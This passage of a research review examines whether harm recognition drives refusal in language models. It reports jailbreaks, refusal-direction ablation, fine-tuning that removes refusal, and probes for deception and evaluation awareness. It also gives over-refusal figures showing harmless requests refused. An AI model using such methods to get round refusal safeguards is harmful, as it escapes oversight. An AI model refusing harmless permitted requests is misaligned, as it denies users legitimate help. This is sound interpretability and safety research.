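By contrast, after 1,000 training steps the subspace for moral content already had a cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and this rose to 0.999. Reblitz-Richardson compares 0.999 with 0.155, but the first is a cosine between stages of pretraining, while the second is between the base model and the assistant. The fairer comparison is 0.757, the cosine between the moral subspace before and after the first stage of instruction training, and it is still far above 0.155.

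The choice of token complicates even this comparison. The moral-content direction comes from the text of the prompts, while both refusal directions come from the decision site. A base model has not learned that its reply begins at a template marker, so it may store quite different things there. Part of the low cosine similarity could therefore reflect a change in the marker's role.

A behavioural test supports the same conclusion, though. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined released OLMo models from five stages of training, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model seldom refused, and ablating the direction extracted from it made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, ablating a direction did reduce refusals. That direction closely resembled the one in the final model, although ablation had a larger effect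 after the later stages.

The precursor may matter more in other models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), adding the base model's refusal direction to a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B made it refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than in the base model. The direction worked less well in Meta's instruction-tuned version. A direction that exists before refusal training can still produce refusals afterwards, either because it overlaps with the new refusal direction or because later layers convert its signal into a refusal.

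## Whether recognising harm produces refusal

Even if recognition and refusal have separate directions, one may still cause the other. They are independent only if changing one doesn't change the other. A doorbell's button and chime are separate parts, but pressing the button rings the chime.

Let $m$ measure how strongly a model registers a request as harmful, and let $r$ measure its tendency to refuse. A simple chain from recognition to refusal is

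$$r = w\,m + s , \qquad \text{and the model refuses if } r > t .$$

The weight $w$ is the strength of the link, $s$ covers every other influence on refusal, such as alarming words, and $t$ is a threshold. Independence means $w = 0$. The angle between the two directions doesn't determine $w$, even when they are perpendicular.

A chain from recognition to refusal can also produce the wrong response. Suppose $w = 1$ and $t = 2$. A harmful request with $m = 3$ and $s = -2$ gives $r = 1$, so the model answers it. A harmless request with $m = 0$ and $s = 2.5$ gives $r = 2.5$, so the model refuses. Neither case shows that $w$ is zero. Making a model refuse harmless requests by raising $r$ directly doesn't show it either, because in a chain refusal doesn't affect recognition. The informative test is to change $m$ and see whether refusals change.

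### Steering recognition on ambiguous prompts

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They disabled the attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that seemed most important for refusal, reasoning that refusal could then no longer contribute to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. With those heads off, they trained a probe to separate the two kinds of prompt and used its weights as the recognition direction.

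They then steered the models towards "harmful" on 100 prompts that have both an innocent and a sinister reading. Half were story openings, such as one in which a woman pours a liquid into a container while no one is looking. The other half asked for information, such as how to remove a persistent stain from fabric. The table shows how many prompts each model treated as harmful and how the steered model responded to them.

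| Model | Treated as harmful, unsteered | Treated as harmful, steered | Refused | Answered with a warning | Answered without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

Mistral and Qwen refused over 93% of the prompts they treated as harmful, as expected if recognising harm leads to refusal. Llama refused fewer than 10% of them and answered the rest with a warning, which fits better with recognition and refusal being independent. Wu and colleagues claim in general that changing recognition doesn't trigger refusal, but their results support this only in Llama and count against it in Mistral and Qwen.

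The evidence that recognising harm leads to refusal in Mistral and Qwen has a weakness: the count of prompts treated as harmful includes refusals. A vector that contained some refusal signal would raise both that count and the number of refusals without changing recognition. Wu and colleagues disabled the refusal heads to prevent this, but they chose those heads by their effect on how the model represents harmful and harmless prompts, which doesn't single out refusal.

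The evidence for independence in Llama is also open to doubt. A model doesn't have to refuse a grim story, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama complied because the prompts broke no rules. Llama may have recognised a sinister theme but no harmful request. The steering also affected fewer prompts in Llama than in the other models, so it may have been too weak to trigger refusal.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues steered on harmful prompts while the refusal heads were still disabled. The refusal rate stayed at 0% at every steering strength, although the replies became more explicit. They call this direct evidence that recognition and refusal are separate mechanisms. But a chain from recognition to refusal would produce the same result. If the disabled heads carry the signal between the two, disabling them sets $w$ to zero, and no increase in $m$ can then produce a refusal.

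They also report that the cosine similarity between their recognition and refusal directions starts near −0.9 in early layers and approaches the chance level in deep ones. They interpret this to mean that the directions are opposed in early layers and independent in deep ones. However, near-chance similarity in deep layers can't show independence, and the negative values may come from how they computed the refusal direction.

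Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts when the heads work normally, and $D_{\text{off}}$ the same difference when they are disabled. The recognition direction approximates $D_{\text{off}}$, and the refusal direction approximates $D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}$, so computing the refusal direction subtracts the recognition signal. If $D_{\text{off}} = (1, 0)$ and $D_{\text{on}} = (0.9, 0.05)$, the two are almost identical, but $D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}} = (-0.1, 0.05)$, which has a cosine similarity of −0.89 with $D_{\text{off}}$. A small effect of the heads could therefore look like strong opposition between recognition and refusal.

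### Separating harm from alarming wording

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, so a model might refuse because of the words rather than the harm. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming wording separately in Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and either did or did not contain words from a fixed list. The harmless prompts with alarming words were XSTest's safe questions, and those without came from Alpaca. A probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts used the activations at the last prompt token to estimate the probability that each prompt was harmful.

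| Prompts | Refused (%) | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 100 | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 100 | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 59 | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 8 | 0.035 |

The model refused every harmful prompt, whether or not it contained alarming words, and the probe scores were almost the same in both cases. In a logistic regression that predicted refusal from both factors, harm had a weight of 5.12 and alarming wording 2.20. The exact size of the harm weight means little because, when every harmful prompt is refused, a regression without some added restriction can keep improving its fit by making that weight larger.

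Kwon therefore repeated the experiment with SmolLM2 1.7B, a model that refuses less readily. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts with them. The weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording, so harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming wording by about 1.7.

This is good evidence that alarming words are not the main reason these models refuse harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that harm is the reason, because all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones came from AdvBench, so AdvBench's style could again be responsible. Kwon's probe gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 but XSTest's unsafe questions only 0.49, so its scores seem to depend partly on where the prompts come from.

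The results for harmless prompts with alarming wording are relevant to the question about killing the lights. Qwen refused 59% of these prompts, yet in a separate check only 12% of XSTest's safe questions scored above 0.5 on the probe. Most of these refusals therefore don't seem to come from mistaking a harmless request for a harmful one. In the equation, $m$ is low for these prompts, and the alarming words raise $s$.

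These over-refusals also distorted an earlier analysis by Kwon, which used XSTest to compute one direction for harmful content and another for refusal. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in deep layers, and Kwon concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. But most mismatches between harm and refusal on XSTest are refusals of harmless questions with alarming words. The refusal direction therefore partly tracked alarming wording, which made it look more separate from harm than it was. Kwon withdrew the conclusion after separating refusal from alarming wording. The same problem may affect other low similarities that depend on refused harmless prompts, including the value of about 0.10 that Joad and colleagues found.

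Kwon then looked for a direction that tracks the decision to refuse when every request is harmful. The paper is mainly about a jailbreak that leaves the model's activations on the prompt unchanged. Under a weakened version of this jailbreak, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The difference of means between these two groups was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (cosine similarity 0.06), but it predicted refusal about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.648 compared with 0.640 for the harm direction. The length of the request and its number of alarming words barely predicted refusal, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

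Requests the model registered as more harmful were somewhat more likely to be refused, which fits the idea that recognising harm leads to refusal. This is only a correlation, but there is also causal evidence. With the full jailbreak in place, adding the harm direction while Qwen wrote its reply restored refusals for 42% of new harmful requests, compared with 13% for random directions of the same length and 0% for the decision direction.

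Although the decision direction failed, the model's activations do contain a signal for the decision. A probe that could use every dimension of the activations predicted refusal with an AUROC of about 0.85, while the best single direction reached 0.73. The decision seems to depend on several dimensions in this model, though 70 requests are too few to tell how many. In SmolLM2, a single direction did as well as the full probe.

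### Tracing a refusal through features

Steering along a direction changes everything the direction represents. Some researchers have instead traced refusals through features, which are the individual units of sparse autoencoders and similar networks. Each feature usually responds to something recognisable.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but refuses to advertise the mixture because it gives off a toxic gas. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which maps how features increase or decrease one another's activity as the model produces the first word of its reply.

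In the graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the danger of mixing them. Those activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for refusing, which in turn promote "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals. The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features:

- When they suppressed the danger features, the refusal features became much less active and the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning.
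- When they suppressed the harmful-request features, the model didn't refuse immediately, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.
- When they suppressed the features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model opened with a warning instead of its usual refusal.

The first two results are what we would expect from a chain, because changing an earlier step changed the refusal. In the second, the model still had the specific knowledge of the danger and used it in its reply without refusing. This resembles Llama's warnings in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The third suggests that a model refuses only if it both recognises a danger and treats the text as a request to an assistant.

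Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement beyond this one prompt. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, activate features for harmful requests in general. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mostly to conversations with an assistant. Features learned from ordinary text alone included very few for refusal. They therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm before safety training, and that safety training then connects these harms to refusal.

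The detailed graph covers only one request, though, and the features capture only part of the model's computation. Some interventions were also very strong, setting features to minus two or three times their normal activity rather than to zero.

The same model refuses for a different reason when it lacks the answer. When asked what sport the invented person Michael Batkin plays, it declines because "can't answer" features are active by default. For Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name switch them off. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "can't answer" features on the Batkin question, the model's top guess became chess. The question is harmless, so at least this kind of refusal doesn't depend on recognising harm.

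### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same link in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the ten features in each layer closest to the usual difference-of-means refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the first word of the reply and kept the 20 most influential across the model.

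Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, while others were specific to some categories. Suppressing the shared features produced many more harmful replies than suppressing the specific ones. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the shared features are closely tied to refusal and that the specific ones probably represent kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs.

In this comparison, they suppressed the specific features while holding the shared ones at their original values. In Llama, this did little to prevent refusals. In another experiment, they suppressed upstream harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features and on the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The table compares these effects with those of suppressing random features, averaged over the seven categories.

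| Model | Suppression rate of refusal features (harm / random) | Drop in probability of "I" (harm / random) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 / 0.19 | 0.37 / 0.04 |

Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that harm features in Llama affect refusal through the refusal features. The harm features affected the start of the reply when the refusal features could respond to them, but had little effect when the researchers held the refusal features fixed. The comparison isn't exact, because one experiment counted harmful replies and the other measured the probability of a single word.

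Yeo and colleagues' results show that some features influence refusal through others, but they don't establish exactly where the boundary between recognising harm and refusing lies. Their method would count a feature for harm in general as a refusal feature, because it would also appear in every category. They also selected all the candidate features for their similarity to a direction that may itself mix harm with refusal.

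Refusal may still depend on recognising harm even if a model keeps refusing after researchers suppress its harm features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports evidence of redundant features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. Such backups might help explain why Shah and colleagues' models still gave safe replies after the team ablated 55 harm directions.

### False alarms and joint effects

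Feature tracing has also revealed an over-refusal that differs from the ones Kwon studied. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about how to detect a bomb but refuses the same question when "bomb" is spelled "B O M B". It replies that it does not give advice about creating explosives, although the question was about detecting them.

They traced a closely related prompt that spells the word the same way and asks how to make a bomb. The harmful-request features were active, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. The model still refused when "make" was replaced with "detect". In the equation, the general harm signal may be high even though the request is harmless, whereas in Kwon's over-refusals the harm signal was low and something else caused the refusal.

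Chen and Lindsey could not find out what activated the harmful-request features, because most of the input came from parts of the computation that their features don't explain. One guess is that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks from safety training, but they found no direct evidence for it. They present the work as preliminary.

In another preliminary study, the signals for harm and refusal act together rather than one after the other. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, when a statement that the user intended harm came first.

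They traced much of this to one feature that is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. The feature reduces the model's attention to the correct answer by interacting with features that detect harm. An attention score depends on a product of signals from two tokens, so the refusal feature has this effect only where a harm feature is also present.

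Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over more features and layers than the refusal feature is. If so, an experimenter could easily change too little of the harm signal to affect refusal, and wrongly conclude that refusal does not depend on it.

### A chain that can fail

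These results are hard to reconcile with recognition and refusal being completely independent. Changing signals of harm changed refusals, or the probability of starting one, in models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Claude families. The best evidence for independence comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, but Yeo and colleagues found a chain from harm recognition to refusal in the same model, and Reblitz-Richardson's interchange test also linked its refusals to moral content. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues' steering made Llama recognise a sinister theme, while its refusals depend on recognising a harmful request.

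The evidence still supports an account in which recognising harm contributes to refusal but doesn't always produce it. A jailbreak can hide a harmful word so that the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful until it has begun to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing even though its activations still mark requests as harmful. Alarming words can also cause a refusal when the model shows little sign of recognising harm, so refusal is partly independent of recognition.

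It remains unclear how strongly recognising harm leads to refusal in any particular model. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction caused many refusals in Llama 3 and far fewer in Qwen2, while Wu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The studies used different model versions, prompts and methods of extracting the directions, so the reversal may have little to do with the models.

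## How the wording of a prompt changes the extracted direction

The wording around a text can change the recorded activations in three ways. It can change what the model attends to. After a question about privacy, for example, the phone number in an email matters more than the date. It can also change what the model is about to write, since a request for a summary and a request for a yes or no answer lead to different next words. Finally, when the wording differs between the two groups of a contrast set, the activations also reflect the differing words. A direction computed from those activations may include all three effects, even if the researcher wanted only the effect of the text.

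Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, distinguish three ways a prompt can affect a model's response. It can change the standard for a judgment, make different information prominent, or change what kind of task the model treats the input as. They kept each input fixed and varied only the prompt. For example, they gave models the same pair of sentences but emphasised either that one might support the other or that the two might conflict. They measured only what the models wrote, so their work doesn't show what changed in the activations.

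### A label that always matches the text

In Zhang and colleagues' contrast set for personal information, the opening sentence always labelled private texts "sensitive" and the others "no private". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of the content and the label.

Suppose again that the first coordinate measures recognition and the second refusal. Private content moves the activation by $c = (2, 0)$. Changing the label from "no private" to "sensitive" moves it by $\ell = (1, 3)$, perhaps because a warning makes the model more cautious. These numbers are invented, but they show what can go wrong. With matching labels, the difference of means is

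$$c + \ell = (2, 0) + (1, 3) = (3, 3) .$$

This vector has equal recognition and refusal components, so the researcher could reasonably call it a composite, even though the private content in this example contributes no refusal. Its cosine similarity is 0.71 with the effect of the content and 0.89 with the effect of the label.

To separate the two effects, the researcher can run the same texts again with the labels swapped. The private texts now come with "no private" and the others with "sensitive", so the difference is

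$$c - \ell = (2, 0) - (1, 3) = (1, -3) .$$

Half the sum of the two differences recovers the content, and half of the first minus the second recovers the label:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(3, 3) + (1, -3)\bigr] = (2, 0), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(3, 3) - (1, -3)\bigr] = (1, 3) .$$

The swapped prompts also give a simple test of an already extracted direction. The table shows how far each group lies along (3, 3), scaled to length 1.

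| Text | Label | Average activation | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | "sensitive" | (3, 3) | 4.24 |
| Private | "no private" | (2, 0) | 1.41 |
| Ordinary | "sensitive" | (1, 3) | 2.83 |
| Ordinary | "no private" | (0, 0) | 0 |

On new texts with matching labels, the direction would rank the private text higher in every pair, but swapping the labels would make it rank the ordinary text higher. High accuracy on new texts with matching labels is therefore little evidence that the direction depends on their content.

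Zhang and colleagues report no swapped-label test and don't say whether their validation texts carried the labels. They steered the models on questions without the opening sentence, so the vector's effect doesn't depend on that sentence. But a vector like (3, 3) would also raise refusals on those questions, because the label added a refusal component when the vector was extracted.

The control could also support the researchers' account. If half the sum were (2, 2), the private content itself would move the model towards both recognition and refusal. The researchers could then steer with the content vector and the label vector separately to test which one makes the model protect personal details.

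### When the effects don't add

The calculation assumes that the label has the same effect on both kinds of text. A model might instead take a warning more seriously when the text really does contain an address. If $x$ is the extra effect of this combination, matching labels give $c + \ell + x$, while swapped labels still give $c - \ell$. The two estimates become

$$c + \tfrac{1}{2}x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell + \tfrac{1}{2}x .$$

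With $x = (0, 2)$, for example, the estimate of the content is (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), so it includes some refusal. A reaction to the contradiction between label and text causes less trouble, because if it is equally strong in both mismatched groups, it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

The choice of estimator matters here as well. A researcher might pool the matched and swapped pairs and compute a principal component from the differences, as Zhang and colleagues did with their matched ones. Ignoring all other variation, the component maximises

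$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v \cdot (c + \ell)\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v \cdot (c - \ell)\bigr)^2 = (v \cdot c)^2 + (v \cdot \ell)^2 .$$

Squaring keeps the label's effect, even though its sign differs between the two sets of pairs. The label's effect, (1, 3), is longer than the content's, (2, 0), so the component has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the label and only 0.47 with the content. Swapping the labels makes the direction worse with this estimator. Averaging the same differences instead gives exactly the content's effect, (2, 0).

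This risk extends beyond invented numbers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compares methods for finding a concept without labelled examples, including the principal component of contrast differences. Most found the most prominent feature in the texts, such as political leaning or toxicity, rather than the feature named in the prompt.

### Breaking the link between format and meaning

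Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran a version of the swapped-label control on a different concept, whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Other researchers had trained probes to detect this distinction, but test prompts usually have multiple-choice options or a fixed layout, so the format matched the purpose just as the label matched the text in the privacy study.

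Devbunova varied whether a prompt was a test and whether it had a benchmark format separately in Llama 3.1 8B. She trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. She trained another on the same data plus conversational test prompts and ordinary chat requests rewritten in a benchmark format. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probes classified as tests.

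| Prompts | Usual contrast | Crossed contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary chat in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format of the prompts. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark and chat prompts used to train it, so length doesn't explain this. Style doesn't seem to either, since rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without a benchmark layout had almost no effect.

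Some of the rewritten prompts accidentally included answers written by the rewriting model. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the usual probe misclassified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. The error rate was higher without them, so researchers who swap labels or formats also need to check what else the rewriting changed.

The evidence that the crossed probe works is weaker than the evidence that the usual one fails. All the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, and Devbunova tested the crossed probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so the probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter instead of a prompt's purpose.

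Work on truth directions shows that whether a direction follows wording or meaning can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so they ranked false statements above true ones. A probe would do this if it tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the word "not".

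Poulis and colleagues then measured two components of the truth signal, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing component explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the stable component explained more. A researcher who extracted a truth direction at layer 7 could have mistaken the reversing component, which behaves like the effect of a label, for the stable one, which behaves like the effect of content.

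They also compared statements with and without an instruction to assess their correctness. The instruction was the same for true and false statements, but it substantially changed the probes' directions. In some cases, it also helped the probes generalise to other factual tasks.

### The same requests with a safety prompt

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of how shared wording affects refusal in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. Developers often put a safety prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, before the user's request. This prompt could help a model recognise harm or make it more likely to refuse harm it already recognises. Zheng and colleagues tested both possibilities with three safety prompts on eight open chat models, each with 7 billion parameters.

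The contrast set was more tightly controlled than most. Each of 100 harmful questions had a harmless partner with the same verb and the same "How to" form. In one pair, the questions were how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The two groups also had almost the same average length, 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, harmful and harmless questions were largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably separate them further. All three prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, usually towards refusal. The table shows how Llama 2's official safety prompt affected the behaviour of four of the models, based on 20 sampled replies to each question.

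| Model | Harmful questions answered, without → with (%) | Harmless questions refused, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 21 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 → 5 | 1 → 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65 → 20 | 0 → 5 |

Llama 2 answered none of the harmful questions even without the safety prompt, so adding the prompt could only increase refusals of harmless ones. In Orca 2, the prompt prevented nearly all the harmful answers and led to only a few more refusals of harmless questions.

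Zheng and colleagues also fitted two separate boundaries to the same activations, one between harmful and harmless questions and one between refused and answered ones. This anticipated the later argument for two directions. But their evidence that recognition stayed the same is fairly weak. They judged it mainly from plots, and they read the activations only at the last input token in the top layer, where much of the signal may concern the reply. They would have missed a change at the end of the user's text or in an earlier layer.

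Their results also show why a template can be identical for both groups and still affect the direction. If a safety prompt moved every question by the same amount $s$, it would cancel:

$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}} + s) - (\mu_{\text{harmless}} + s) = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} .$$

But Zheng and colleagues found that the movement towards refusal was especially clear for harmful questions. Suppose the prompt moves harmful questions from (2, 0) to (2, 2) and harmless ones from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The difference of means changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1), so the shared safety prompt adds refusal to a direction that contained only recognition.

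### Separating a request's goal from its framing

The goal of a request is what the user wants, and its framing is how the user presents it, for instance as a plain question or as part of a story. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,269 prompts that vary the two separately. They used GPT-4.1 to put the same goal in different framings and different goals in the same framing.

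They then trained a small network to turn a model's activation into two vectors. The goal vector should be similar for prompts with the same goal, and the framing vector for prompts with the same framing. The table shows how much of each vector's variance the goal and the framing explained.

| Model | Goal vector: by goal (%) | Goal vector: by framing (%) | Framing vector: by goal (%) | Framing vector: by framing (%) |
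|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Vicuna 7B | 37 | 17 | 19 | 26 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30 | 18 | 20 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

The separation between goal and framing is only partial. In Llama, the framing vector reflects the goal almost as much as the framing. Farzam and colleagues didn't aim for complete separation, because some goals fit naturally with some framings and a fluent prompt will reflect this.

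They also found that the goal and framing signals were strongest at different layers, and suggest that models process the two through distinct pathways. Different peaks alone don't establish this, since one pathway could make different information easy to read at different layers. The nonlinear network was also trained to separate the two signals. Its results show that the activations contain enough information to distinguish goal from framing to some extent, but not that each has its own direction in the residual stream.

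The design of the collection is more useful than the network for extracting a harmfulness direction. If harmful and harmless goals appear equally often in each framing, the separate effects of the framings cancel out in the difference of means. Swapping labels works the same way, but with two labels instead of many framings.

### Forcing a one-letter answer

Changing only the required answer format can also change how strongly a model's activations point towards refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge as open-ended questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time, but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

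They extracted a refusal direction from other data and measured its cosine similarity with the activations at layer 11. For the questions that the model mostly refused in open-ended form, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice scores were close to those of harmless prompts, which were about 0.03, while a reference set of harmful prompts scored 0.34.

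That comparison changed the answer options, the system prompt and the required answer at once. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore added the parts separately and measured the probability of "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals. With the question and options alone, the probability was about 0.5. Telling the model to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05, whichever of three wordings they used and whether they put the instruction in the system prompt or the user's message. Telling it only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

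Some of this drop is unsurprising, because a model that follows the instruction can't begin with "I". The lower cosine suggests that the refusal signal was already weaker before the model answered. But the part-by-part results cover only the first word, not the cosine, so the instruction may not account for the whole change in the activations. In Qwen3 8B, the cosines for both formats were close to zero, and the model had refused only 67 of the questions.

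They present the result as evidence that a prompt's format can determine whether the same hazardous content activates refusal. But they didn't extract a harmfulness direction, so recognition may have weakened too, or stayed the same. Either way, a contrast set of multiple-choice prompts could yield a direction that captures much less refusal than one extracted from open-ended requests. The result is also a reason for some caution about Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, which forces a choice between "Certainly" and "No". A direction may affect that choice differently from how it affects an ordinary reply.

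### A vague question and a precise one

The wording of the question also matters when a researcher asks a model what it has recognised. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can detect a change to its own activations. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B towards a concept, such as bread or fear, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped and asked the model about the steering.

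For the precise question, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and asked whether it detected one. For the vague question, they asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". They measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model answered "yes" after an injection and how often it answered "no" without one, so guessing would score 50%. With no other information in the prompt, the model scored 50.1% on the precise question and 68% on the vague one. Across six versions of the prompt, most with an added background document, it scored 42% to 70% on the precise question and 68% to 84% on the vague one.

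Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. The first is that refusal training may be a cause, because a model that has learned to deny having internal states might treat the precise question, but not the vague one, as a cue for such a denial. They cite an experiment by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which ablating a refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also suggest that models represent what is prominent more naturally than what someone did to their activations.

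The researchers also acknowledge a simpler possibility: the vague question may just be easier. If steering makes bread more prominent, the model can truthfully say that a concept seems salient without detecting any intervention. The advantage also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.2% on the precise question without a document and only 37.9% with a document arguing that introspection is possible, while the smaller Qwen model showed the opposite pattern.

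The experiment still shows that a model's answer can be a poor measure of what its activations contain. The researchers asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, and measured how much information its late layers held about the right choice. The layers held the most information when the prompt used a poetic question about whether anything was "echoing", even though the model's yes-or-no answers to that wording were no better than chance. A model may likewise represent private or harmful content internally when it answers that it doesn't recognise any, and a different question might produce a different answer.

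### Designing a better contrast set

The simplest safeguard is to put the same neutral template, such as "Read the following text", around both groups of texts. A neutral template doesn't mention privacy, harm or safety, and it doesn't ask for a judgment. If the template asked whether the text contained personal information, the model would be about to output "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, and the extracted direction would partly reflect that difference in the next word. A researcher who needs such a question can have "yes" mean that the text is private in half of the prompts and "no" mean it in the other half, so that the effect of the answer cancels in the average.

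Some researchers may still want a label, because it draws the model's attention to a concept that a neutral template doesn't emphasise. They should then run every text with both labels, so that they don't mistake a difference in topic for an effect of the label. They should also average the differences before computing a direction, for the reason given above.

A probe's accuracy is easier to interpret alongside that of a classifier that uses no activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, while a classifier that used only surface facts, such as the type of instruction and the style of wording, reached 0.80. The probe therefore improved on the surface facts by 17 points, although it beat guessing by 47. For texts with matching labels, a classifier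 given only the label would score 100%, so no probe could improve on it.

A single template can also have quirks of its own, so a sound extraction uses several paraphrases. If paraphrase $j$ gives the direction $v + e_j$, where $e_j$ is its particular quirk, the average over $n$ paraphrases is

$$v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j .$$

If the quirks of different paraphrases are unrelated and have a typical length $\sigma$, averaging over $n$ paraphrases reduces them to a length of about $\sigma / \sqrt{n}$, so four paraphrases halve the error. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the paraphrases share, so using ten ways of saying "sensitive" can't replace swapping the label.

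The wording of a prompt can have a large effect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examines deception probes trained with pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and 5.8%. Some pairs may have asked for different kinds of dishonesty, so these figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. They still suggest that trying different instructions matters more than testing every layer with a single instruction.

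Paraphrases also provide a baseline for judging a direction. *CG-Probes* (2026), which covers probes for patients' questions, reports that for two of the properties it studies, changing the property while keeping the topic moved a question 3.7 and 6.2 times as far along the probe's direction as paraphrasing did. If paraphrasing a prompt moved it as far along a privacy direction as removing an address did, that direction would be a poor measure of privacy.

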